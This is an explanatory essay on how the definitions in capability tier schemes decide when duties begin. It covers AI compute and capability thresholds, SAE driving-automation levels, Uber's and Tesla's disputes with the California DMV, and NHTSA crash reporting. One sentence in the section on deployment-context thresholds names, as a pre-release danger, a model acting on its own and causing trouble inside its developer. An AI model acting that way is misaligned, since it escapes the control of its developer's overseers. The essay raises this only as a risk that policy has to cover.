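# How the definitions in capability tier schemes decide when obligations begin

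## What a capability tier scheme is and what sets off its duties

A capability tier scheme is a set of ordered levels for sorting machines by what they can do. Carmakers and regulators use the SAE levels for driving automation, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself under all conditions). The AI company Anthropic numbers its tiers of safeguards as AI Safety Levels, and some laws separate the largest AI models from the rest by the amount of computation used to train them. Reaching a level often brings duties, such as tighter security, a limit on release, a report to a regulator, or liability for a crash. A developer whose system is one level lower has fewer duties, or none yet.

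Such a scheme has four parts. A tier is one of its levels, and a boundary is the wording or number that separates one tier from the next. An obligation is a duty, and a trigger is the event that makes it apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, gives an example from banking. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important (the tier), and the Federal Reserve supervises them more strictly (the obligation). The boundary is $250 billion, and the trigger is a bank's assets reaching that figure.

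A bank's accountants add up its assets anyway, so the trigger for a duty comes soon after the bank crosses the boundary. With AI, the trigger can come months later. A model may acquire an ability, but if the duty depends on a test result or a company's formal determination, it doesn't apply until someone runs the test or the company makes the determination.

### Schemes that describe and schemes that bind

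Some schemes only describe and don't impose duties. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds of damage or more than 1,000 deaths, but the label alone doesn't oblige any company to act. The SAE levels are also only descriptive. Duties arise when another document refers to the description. A road law can require a permit for cars at a certain level, a contract can shift rights between two companies once a system reaches a named level, and a company policy can promise stronger safeguards at the next one. People who write a description usually want a shared vocabulary for engineers, but once a law uses it, the same words determine who needs a permit and from what date.

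AI companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies that link AI capabilities to safeguards, started as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Under a binding scheme, a developer must take specified steps if its model has a specified capability. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further protection. A model that crosses it may need closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The developer then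 uses the second threshold to decide whether the model, with those safeguards in place, is fit for release or further training, so a model that crosses the first threshold can still be released on schedule.

### What a boundary can measure

*The California Report* defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies closer scrutiny to whatever lies above it. It also acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while thresholds sort them into classes, so two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Which models face closer scrutiny therefore depends heavily on the quantity chosen.

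A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses in training. It is the easiest boundary to apply. Developers estimate the number for their own budgets before training starts, so they know early whether a duty is coming, and data-centre operators can in principle check it. But training compute is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms get more ability from the same computation. It also leaves out computation at the time of use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed training-compute thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none of them covers this. Yet an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that samples many answers or reasons at greater length. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a threat to the whole approach.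 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude, as does most later work, that compute should be used to select models for closer inspection, not to decide whether a release may go ahead.

A capability threshold describes an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It is the most common type in company frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents it as a compromise because it is more closely tied to harm than a compute count and easier to measure than risk. But it reflects little of what else affects the danger, such as how many people would misuse the ability and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that ignores the likelihood of harm may set its thresholds too strictly. General tests can also miss narrow dangers, and *Frontier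 AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of systems trained on specialised data, which might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall.

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given harm. Other industries use such limits routinely. In US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risk thresholds come closest to what people care about, and they put cyber and biological dangers into the same units. But there is no record of AI failures comparable to aviation's, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to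 help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

A threshold can also depend on the conditions of a model's use. The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 allow "deployment contexts" to define a threshold. Meta, for instance, considers whether it plans a closed deployment, a limited release or publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Such a threshold reflects how widely available the model will be, which no test of the model alone can show, and the developer knows its own release plans. But it can miss dangers that come before release, such as a thief copying the weights during training or a model acting on its own and causing trouble inside the company.

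### Five choices that fix the starting date

No one can know that a duty applies until the quantity the scheme uses can be measured or estimated. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they get test scores only after development and user numbers only after release. A rule about handling training data therefore cannot sensibly depend on user numbers, because training is over by the time they are available. A capability threshold can refer to a model's raw ability or to its ability in a particular setting, such as in the hands of an expert attacker, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds for often not specifying which. Test results also depend on the software around the model, so the same model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with next year's.

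*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares compute thresholds set above, at and below the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day. A threshold above the frontier would apply only to future models, whose new abilities are hard to predict. One at the frontier may take effect after dangerous abilities have already appeared. One below the frontier is the most cautious option but may burden developers unnecessarily.

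Capability lines move less visibly, through changes in the baseline that models are compared with. Many of these lines concern uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could achieve without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. Measured uplift grows as models improve if the baseline stays at a fixed year, but if the baseline keeps moving to the present, each new model may add only a little to the last, so that none crosses the line while the total danger grows. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

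In company frameworks, internal teams are the first to assess whether a model has reached a tier. A Frontier Model Forum (2025) report on third-party assessments gives outsiders a supporting role "where appropriate". Most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, which helps, but both work for the same company. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" if each company alone determines whether the policy covers it. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model. They can check a compute count only by monitoring the computers, and they may have no way to check the size of a training dataset.

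The interval between assessments matters because results become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends allowing for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time, since users often find ways to get more out of a model within months of its release. Time and expense are reasons to assess less often. Automated comparisons with older models take days, closer tests of a worrying ability can take a couple of weeks, and trials with human volunteers are too expensive to repeat for every model.

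Finally, a scheme needs a default for unclear evidence. Duties can start once someone has shown that the capability is present (rule-in), or once the developer can no longer show that it is absent (rule-out). While the evidence is unclear, rule-in leaves the public exposed to the risk, and rule-out makes the developer pay for safeguards that may prove unnecessary. Under rule-out, duties can also begin without anyone having demonstrated the danger, because a test that every strong model passes can no longer show that any of them lacks the capability. Something similar happened at Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026) says the company's preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Anthropic could not say whether some models had definitely passed them, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

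### An invented example

In an invented example, a company's policy requires stronger security for any model that can perform a certain task, and sets the threshold at 65% on a test. A new model scores 62%, with an error of 8 points either way, so its true ability lies between 54% and 70%. Under rule-in, the duty does not apply, because the score is below the threshold and nobody has shown the capability. Under rule-out, the duty applies at once, because the company cannot exclude a true ability above 65%.

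If the score rises by 2 points a month as engineers refine the model, with the error unchanged, then under rule-in it passes 65% after a month and a half. A company that tests every three months finds 68% in month three, and the duty begins. A company that tests every six months finds 74% in month six, so the same duty begins three months later.

A stricter version of rule-in requires the whole range to clear the line. The model then needs a score of 73%, and the month-three test, with a range of 60% to 76%, is inconclusive. Both companies have to wait until month six, so testing more often does not produce an earlier answer.

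| How the policy treats doubt | Score that starts the duty | When the model reaches it | Duty begins, tests every 3 months | Duty begins, tests every 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-out | 57% | Before the first test | First test | First test |
| Rule-in, on the score alone | 65% | Month 1.5 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| Rule-in, whole range above the line | 73% | Month 5.5 | Month 6 | Month 6 |

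The lowest and highest of these scores are 16 points apart, or eight months of improvement at this pace, even though the policy could read "65%" in all three cases.

### Why anyone would write a vague boundary

A drafter could remove much of this doubt by writing the test, the treatment of error and the schedule into the boundary, but company frameworks seldom do this. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum observed that all the biological thresholds it reviewed depended on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, which left developers to judge how much uplift was enough to cross them. Nine months later, its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) made the same observation about several cyber thresholds and again suggested that the industry agree on what "significant" means.

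Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. A numerical speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an "unreasonable rate of speed" is a standard. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's argument that rules take more work to write, because the lawmaker must settle their content in advance, while standards are harder to predict and apply, because someone must settle their content later. When the technology changes quickly, a rule's clarity becomes a disadvantage because of the work needed to rewrite it.

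There are two good reasons to leave a threshold vague. First, developers may not yet know where to set it. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), listed abilities that might call for stronger safeguards but didn't set thresholds for them, because the exact thresholds were "not clear at present". Any number chosen then would have been a guess. Second, precise tests go out of date. Once the best models all score close to 100% on a test, neither the test nor a threshold based on it can distinguish between them.

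If a tier's definition leaves a word like "significant" undefined, a developer with a product to release can look at the test results before deciding what the word means, and an outsider will struggle to show that it decided wrongly. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. They use this to argue for risk thresholds, but it also supports any other threshold that a company sets before it sees the results.

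The case for broad wording also depends on outside oversight. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that policymakers begin mostly with high-level principles, since detailed rules date quickly and encourage box-ticking. As part of the same recommendation, they ask regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply, and they expect the requirements to grow more specific over time. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. A company that writes a broad boundary and then judges its own models against it has the flexibility they recommend without the oversight.

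A precise threshold can also be revised. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that any threshold fixed in law or in insurers' standard policies remain open to change, and *The California Report* calls for lawmakers to be able to change what is measured as well as the cutoff number. A precise threshold with a scheduled review would address most of the worry about outdated tests, provided that the developer whose model is approaching the threshold does not control the review.

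## 2013 to 2021: driving-automation levels and the makers who assign them

The driving-automation levels come from J3016, an engineering standard whose current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, reviews each of its standards at least every five years. The volunteers who write them act as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, so no single carmaker controls the review of the boundaries between levels. But each carmaker decides which level its own product is in, and the standard contains no test that an outsider could use to check that decision.

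### From five levels to six

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, published a scheme first, in May 2013. Several states were becoming test beds for self-driving cars and had asked it how to run the tests safely. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* set out five levels. A level 0 car gave warnings at most. A level 1 car could control steering or speed, but not both together. A level 2 car could control both, so the driver could have hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time. A level 3 driver no longer had to watch the road constantly, but had to be available to take over after a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". A level 4 car drove an entire trip by itself.

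SAE International published the first edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, in January 2014. The committee largely adopted a July 2013 scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level, level 5, for a car that can drive anywhere a person can. This edition defined only levels 3 to 5 in detail.

NHTSA and SAE used the same level numbers for different things. NHTSA counted electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, as level 1, and had made it compulsory on new light vehicles from the 2011 model year. Every new American car was therefore already at level 1 or above on NHTSA's scale. SAE leaves out systems that intervene only for a moment, so it puts a car with only stability control at level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also level 1 for NHTSA and level 0 for SAE,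 because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. A permit rule starting at "level 1" would have covered all new cars under NHTSA's scheme but only some of them under SAE's. A driverless taxi confined to one city and a car that could go anywhere would both have been level 4 for NHTSA, while SAE puts them at levels 4 and 5 respectively. NHTSA later switched to SAE's levels, and its *Levels of Automation* describes level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and levels 4 and 5 as "system drives, you ride".

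### The questions that separate the levels

SAE bases its definitions on the dynamic driving task, its term for everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. A person or the system must then either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed a feature, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

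| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Limits of place and weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stands ready | Yes |
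| 4, high | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full | System | System | System | None |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is level 1. If the car also steers to stay in its lane, the combination is level 2. A feature that does all the driving in a motorway traffic jam, and hands control back when the jam clears, is level 3. A driverless taxi in a city centre is level 4, and so is a feature that parks the car after its owner has walked away. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip.

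The limits in the last column of the table are largely independent of the other columns. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades because their enclosed tracks keep out anything unexpected. A level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. Makers choose the limits, and SAE acknowledges that they may do so for business as well as technical reasons. A car still counts as level 5 if it pulls over in a white-out that would also stop a human driver, or if it stays within the United States only because the law keeps it out of Canada.

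### Between level 2 and level 3

A level 2 feature steers, accelerates and brakes, but under the SAE definitions the person is still the driver, even if the car seems to be driving itself. The feature recognises some events on the road, and the driver has to notice the rest and respond to them, at any time and without warning.

At level 3 the system does all of the detecting and responding within its domain. The person in the driving seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away from the road but must be able to respond to a request to take over. SAE International compares the request to a fire alarm, which people notice even when they aren't listening for it. The user must also react to an obvious fault that the system hasn't reported. For example, the user should take the wheel if a tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen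 out of a wing mirror.

After a level 3 system issues a takeover request, it keeps driving for "at least several seconds", and SAE gives no more exact figure. It then switches off "an appropriate time" after the request. A level 4 system may switch off only once a driver has taken over or the system has brought the car to a safe stop.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, applied this boundary to two products in an interview with SAE International soon after the 2021 revision. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, with a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Wendling classed it as level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so the driver has to watch in case another car cuts in or something falls off a truck. She put Tesla's Autopilot at level 2 for the same reason. On a quiet stretch of motorway, either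 product might behave exactly like a level 3 car. The level depends on whether the maker undertakes that the system will handle hazards like these or tells the driver to look out for them.

Some suppliers advertise "Level 2-Plus" for products they see as falling between Levels 2 and 3. Wendling replied that "there are no in-betweens", and the standard rules out fractions such as 2.5. If a feature needs a person to watch the road some of the time, and that person can't know in advance when, they have to watch all of the time.

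### What each revision changed

The three revisions kept the levels' numbering, but each settled what belongs on one side of a boundary or the other. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2016) gave all six levels full definitions and set the lower limit of driving automation at "sustained" performance of the driving task. This excluded emergency braking and stability control, which act only for a moment. The document also replaced most uses of "driving mode", a loose term for situations such as motorway merging, with "operational design domain", so the limits of a level 4 feature became a list of conditions that its maker specifies.

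SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2018) addressed the line between levels 3 and 4 in a new note to the definition of fallback. According to the note, a level 3 feature may sometimes bring the car to a safe stop by itself, for instance when there is an empty hard shoulder beside it. It stays at level 3 because it can't do so everywhere. Wendling gave the example of a bridge without shoulders, where it would fail. A level 4 feature has to manage the stop whenever one is needed. The 2018 text also grouped levels 1 and 2 under the name "driver support" to distinguish them more clearly from the levels at which the system does all the driving.

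In 2018, after "considerable debate" about whether a vehicle built to run without a driver on board could be level 3, the committee kept such vehicles at levels 4 and 5. It left the question to the next revision, which it was to write with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under that revision, published in 2021, a driverless vehicle can be level 3 if a person elsewhere stands ready to take over by remote control.

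This required a definition of what remote staff do. Wendling described a driverless taxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre steers it around with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the taxi is level 3. If the person sends instructions and the taxi makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the taxi is level 4. The manoeuvre looks the same from the street, so an operator could move its fleet across the boundary just by changing how its office staff work. ISO publishes the same text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) and has since marked it for revision.

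### Levels that follow from the maker's intention

Under the standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". According to SAE International, nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level. By definition, the line between levels 2 and 3 depends on what the maker expects the driver to do, which tests can't reveal. So the maker assigns the level based on what it knows from design, development and testing, and tells users in the owner's manual and elsewhere what the feature can and can't do.

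Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. A level 5 feature remains level 5 when it encounters a road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving remains the fallback-ready user, even though they are no longer ready to take over.

An invented example shows how far this goes. A company has written software that can drive around a city centre in fair weather and pull over by itself if something breaks. It installs the same software in three cars:

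- It sells the first car to the public. The manual tells the driver to watch the road at all times, and a camera sets off an alarm if the driver looks away.
- The second is a taxi with nobody in the driving seat.
- The third is a prototype of the taxi. An employee sits at the wheel, watches the road and is ready to brake.

The first car is level 2 and the taxi is level 4. The prototype is also level 4, because SAE specifies that a test driver's supervision does not change a feature designed for level 4 into a level 2 feature.

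Now a cyclist swerves in front of each car and the software reacts too late. The driver of the first car brakes, and so does the employee in the prototype. The two incidents would look the same on video, because the same code makes the same mistake and a person brakes in time. But the driver was doing her share of the driving task, while the employee was catching an error in a system that is meant to work alone. The taxi hits the cyclist, but the collision does not by itself take the taxi out of level 4.

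A note in the standard complicates the first car's label by describing level 2 features as "capable of only limited" detection and response. Read strictly, the note would exclude software that can detect and respond to everything, whatever the manual tells the driver. However, SAE describes the elements of each level as minimum capabilities, not maximum ones, and treats the maker's design intention as decisive throughout. A looser reading that allows such software at level 2 therefore fits the rest of the document better. The choice may matter little in practice, because outsiders would struggle to show that the software has no gaps, and the company's engineers could probably name some event that it would miss.

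If a law attaches a duty to level 4, the maker's intention can make that duty start earlier or later. A prototype intended for level 4 counts as level 4 from its first day on the road, perhaps years before anyone would trust it to drive unsupervised. A car on public sale stays at level 2 for as long as the company tells drivers to watch the road, however good the software becomes. The company could later move it to level 4 by rewriting the manual and switching off the driver-monitoring camera's alarm, without changing the driving code.

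### A convention for engineers, and its critics

SAE describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative" and as technical, not legal. Use of the standard is voluntary. A feature that doesn't meet the definition of level 4 is at another level, and SAE considers it a mistake to call the feature "unsafe" or "non-compliant" for that reason. SAE also warns that words such as "drive" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. Yet SAE lists "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among the standard's purposes. Several road laws have adopted the levels. Unless such a law provides otherwise, it also adopts the maker's right to assign them.

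SAE insists that the level numbers are names and that level 4 is not "better" than level 3. Many people understandably read them as a ranking, since the levels run from 0 to 5 and the top two are called "high" and "full" automation. The committee itself writes of a "step-wise progression through the levels" when explaining how it adapted the German scheme. *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage*, an article on the car-enthusiast site The Autopian, argues that the levels describe how a person and a car share the work, and that numbering them hides this.

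Philip Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, traces much of the confusion to the levels' engineering point of view. Koopman (2021) proposed a separate set of "Vehicle Automation Modes" for public discussion, based on the responsibilities of the car's user. He meant them to complement the SAE levels, which engineers would keep using. A shorter version, PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, adds that a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a safer car.

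By January 2019, SAE had redrawn its chart of the levels for consumers (SAE International, *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic*, 2019). Wendling conceded in 2021 that her committee colleagues had found no correct way to depict the task of watching the road and responding. That task separates level 2 from level 3, the boundary that a car buyer most needs to understand.

Level 3 itself has attracted harsher criticism. The Autopian's writer asks how much time a person gets to take over, and what happens if that person is asleep or drunk. The article also quotes an unnamed automated-driving engineer at a large carmaker, who called the level "potentially incredibly dangerous" and said that "everyone is just guessing" how to implement it. By his account, when lane markings disappear, most systems can project the lane another 50 to 120 metres, which gives about three seconds of safe driving.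 Satellite positioning and the car in front can extend that to as much as 30 seconds, but the time is useful only if the system detects that it needs help.

One anonymous engineer is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the standard supports him on the main point, since "several seconds" and "an appropriate time" let each maker choose a number. Wendling argues that a level 3 system must handle every urgent situation itself and hand over only afterwards, and she notes that Germany has put this into law. A car built that way wouldn't rely on a distracted person to take over within three seconds in an emergency. If the person never responds, some cars stop in their lane, and SAE treats that stop as outside its classification. A classification can reasonably leave such matters to regulators, but a buyer who is told only that a car is "level 3" doesn't learn how it handles them.

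In *Driving Automation Definitions*, his short guide to J3016, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith defends the levels by reducing them to one question, whether a person is expected to pay attention. If so, he holds, that person is still driving, however much the car helps. He also treats a stated level, together with its operational design domain, as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do. On this view it makes sense for the maker to assign the level, since nobody else can make the promise. Wendling defends J3016 more modestly, as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is complete and consistent. She points out that its critics need its vocabulary even to argue with it, and says it is a document for engineers, who should be willing to read it closely.

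Neither defence does much to stop a maker from picking the level that suits it. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* says that nobody enforces the levels, so companies interpret them as they please. Wendling expects liability and competitors to restrain a company that sells a level 2 feature as level 3. That is plausible, because an exaggerated promise can fail in public. But a company that labels a capable feature level 2 has promised less than it could deliver, so a rival has little reason to complain. The label also leaves the driver responsible for watching the road and exempts the car from any duty that a law reserves for level 3 and above.

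## 2016 to 2026: road rules that attach duties to a driving level

California requires companies to hold a permit before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads and to report on the tests to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Driver-assistance features require neither the permit nor the reports. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2012, before NHTSA or SAE had published any levels. The law defines a vehicle as autonomous if it has the "capability" to drive with no person physically controlling or monitoring it. Uber and Tesla each argued that their cars fell outside that definition, and the DMV accepted only Tesla's argument.

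### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving cars, each with a person in the driver's seat to monitor it and an engineer alongside. According to Fortune (2016), 20 other companies, including Google, Ford and Tesla, had testing permits, but Uber had none. Brian Soublet, the California DMV's chief counsel, wrote to Uber the same day that its launch "would have been permissible" with a permit but was illegal without one (quoted in Transport Topics, *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*).

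Uber replied that the law did not cover its cars because they needed constant monitoring by a person and so lacked the capability to drive without it. Anthony Levandowski, the vice president in charge of the technology, compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, whose drivers also had to be able to take control at any time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reported that Uber called its cars "self-driving" but not "autonomous".

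Read literally, the definition gave Uber some support, since its cars could not yet drive safely unsupervised. But companies put a person behind the wheel of a test car because the system isn't ready to drive alone. If a car that needed supervision fell outside the definition, hardly any test with a safety driver would require a permit, and the duty to get one would begin only when testing was nearly over.

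Getting the permit would have taken Uber little time. The DMV had urged the company for months to apply, according to emails that The Verge obtained through a public records request, and its director later offered to help with a review that could take as little as three days. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, as Fortune (2017) reported. The DMV said it had issued them improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles. The revocation took the cars off the road, but Uber and the DMV never settled what "capability" meant. In March 2017 Uber said it would apply for a permit, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). Its cars had been on the city's streets since at least September 2016.

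The wording that California used until 2026 rules out Uber's argument. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) prints the old testing rules together with the proposed changes. The old rules defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that performs the driving task but needs a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously, so having an employee monitor the car did not change its status.

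### Tesla's city-driving software

The same rules excluded vehicles whose driver-assistance systems could not keep driving without a person's constant control or active monitoring. To a bystander, a test car that needs continuous supervision looks the same as a customer's car that needs active monitoring.

In its letters to the DMV in 2020 and 2021, Tesla claimed the exclusion for City Streets, the city-driving part of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. It wrote that City Streets would remain a level 2 feature because the car could not perform the whole driving task. It added that no Autopilot or FSD feature made its cars autonomous, "whether singularly or collectively", apparently echoing the exclusion's phrase "singularly or in combination".

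The Verge reported that DMV staff attended several demonstrations of the test version of FSD and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before agreeing with Tesla that the software was level 2. At a demonstration in November 2020, they found that the car could not do some kinds of driving safely. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, wrote that the department would make sure Tesla had the right permits if the feature's capabilities came to meet the legal definition. Until then, Tesla could let customers use unfinished software on public streets without a testing permit.

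Uber's cars in 2016 and Tesla's in 2020 both drove themselves through city traffic and needed a person ready to correct them. Under the SAE standard, they differ in the maker's design intent. Uber's employees were supervising a prototype of a driverless taxi, while Tesla's customers were drivers with an assistant. That distinction is less convincing because Tesla sold the assistant under the name Full Self-Driving. The DMV based its finding largely on what the software could do at the time, so it needs to repeat the assessment as the software improves, but the rules set no date for doing so.

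### The federal duty to report crashes

Federal regulators attached a duty to level 2 as well. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing general order that requires named companies to report certain crashes in which a driving system was engaged. It served the first version on 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Before the order, manufacturers gave the agency some crash data, but only every quarter, and the reports did not identify cars with automated features. Manufacturers had to report a death only if someone had alleged a defect.

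NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version, in force since 16 June 2025. It takes its levels from the SAE standard, classing levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS) and level 2 as advanced driver assistance. A prototype counts as an ADS if its maker intends the finished system to be one, even with a safety operator on board. Uber's 2016 argument would have failed under this order too.

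Either kind of system counts as engaged if it was in use, or someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company is therefore not exempt from reporting just because its software handed control back two seconds before impact. The group determines what the company must report and how soon.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
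| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000, none of the above | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
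| Property damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Suppose a company installs the same software in a customer's level 2 car and a level 4 driverless taxi. Each car hits a parked van hard enough to need a tow truck, but nobody is hurt and no airbag goes off. The company must report the taxi's crash within five days but doesn't have to report the other crash.

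The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, which can be much later than the crash. Notice can be a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. Late or untruthful reporting can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

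NHTSA has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original within two months. The second amendment took effect in May 2023 and, according to Ballard Spahr (2023), added to the order several reporting practices that NHTSA already required. The third made the largest cuts. Before that amendment, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. They also had to report level 2 crashes that ended in a tow, and every ADS crash, however slight.

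NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give the reasons for extending the deadline from one day to five. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while NHTSA's own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to telephone about the worst crashes anyway. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why a tow-away should still matter at level 3 and no longer at level 2. NHTSA justifies that difference by pointing to the greater control an ADS has over the driving.

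During a public consultation in 2026, one commenter asked NHTSA to drop level 2 from the order. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It kept the order unchanged and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. The reporting duty currently lasts for three years from April 2025.

### What the crash counts can't show

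NHTSA expects about 3,704 new level 2 crash reports a year from 43 companies, and about 5,425 ADS reports from 67. The ADS total is higher partly because ADS companies must report more kinds of crashes, so it doesn't show that more automated cars crash more often. Nearly half of the ADS reports, 2,615, cover minor crashes that a level 2 maker would not have to report. The remaining 2,810 include tow-aways, which level 2 makers also leave out.

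These are also planning estimates. NHTSA says the level 2 figure is consistent with what it has been receiving. The ADS figure is far above the historical record. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, or about 370 a year. Growing robotaxi fleets may account for some of the gap.

Actual counts for single companies are no easier to interpret. Tesla reported 207 level 2 crashes for May 2026, its highest monthly figure, according to Electrek's (2026) analysis of NHTSA's files. At that rate, it would report about 2,500 crashes a year, two-thirds of the level 2 reports that NHTSA expects from the whole industry. According to The Verge, Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes by the time NHTSA opened an audit of its late reports, and it accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes.

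Crash counts alone can't establish whether Tesla's systems are more dangerous than its rivals'. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. A maker whose cars transmit crash data learns of an airbag deployment almost at once, while a maker without that data may depend on the owner to report the crash, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that better data collection can by itself produce a higher count.

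A severe crash can also destroy a car's communications equipment, in which case Tesla's automated system receives no data, as Senator Markey's office pointed out in a 2026 letter. Makers whose cars transmit crash data could therefore look worse than others on moderate crashes while still missing some fatal ones.

Companies also report the level of the system involved in a crash. NHTSA found that they had sometimes reported a level 2 system as ADS, or the reverse, and it has been working with them to correct the files. To check the level, an outsider would look in the report for the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative, but a company may ask NHTSA to keep all three confidential. Electrek says that Tesla redacts nearly every detail.

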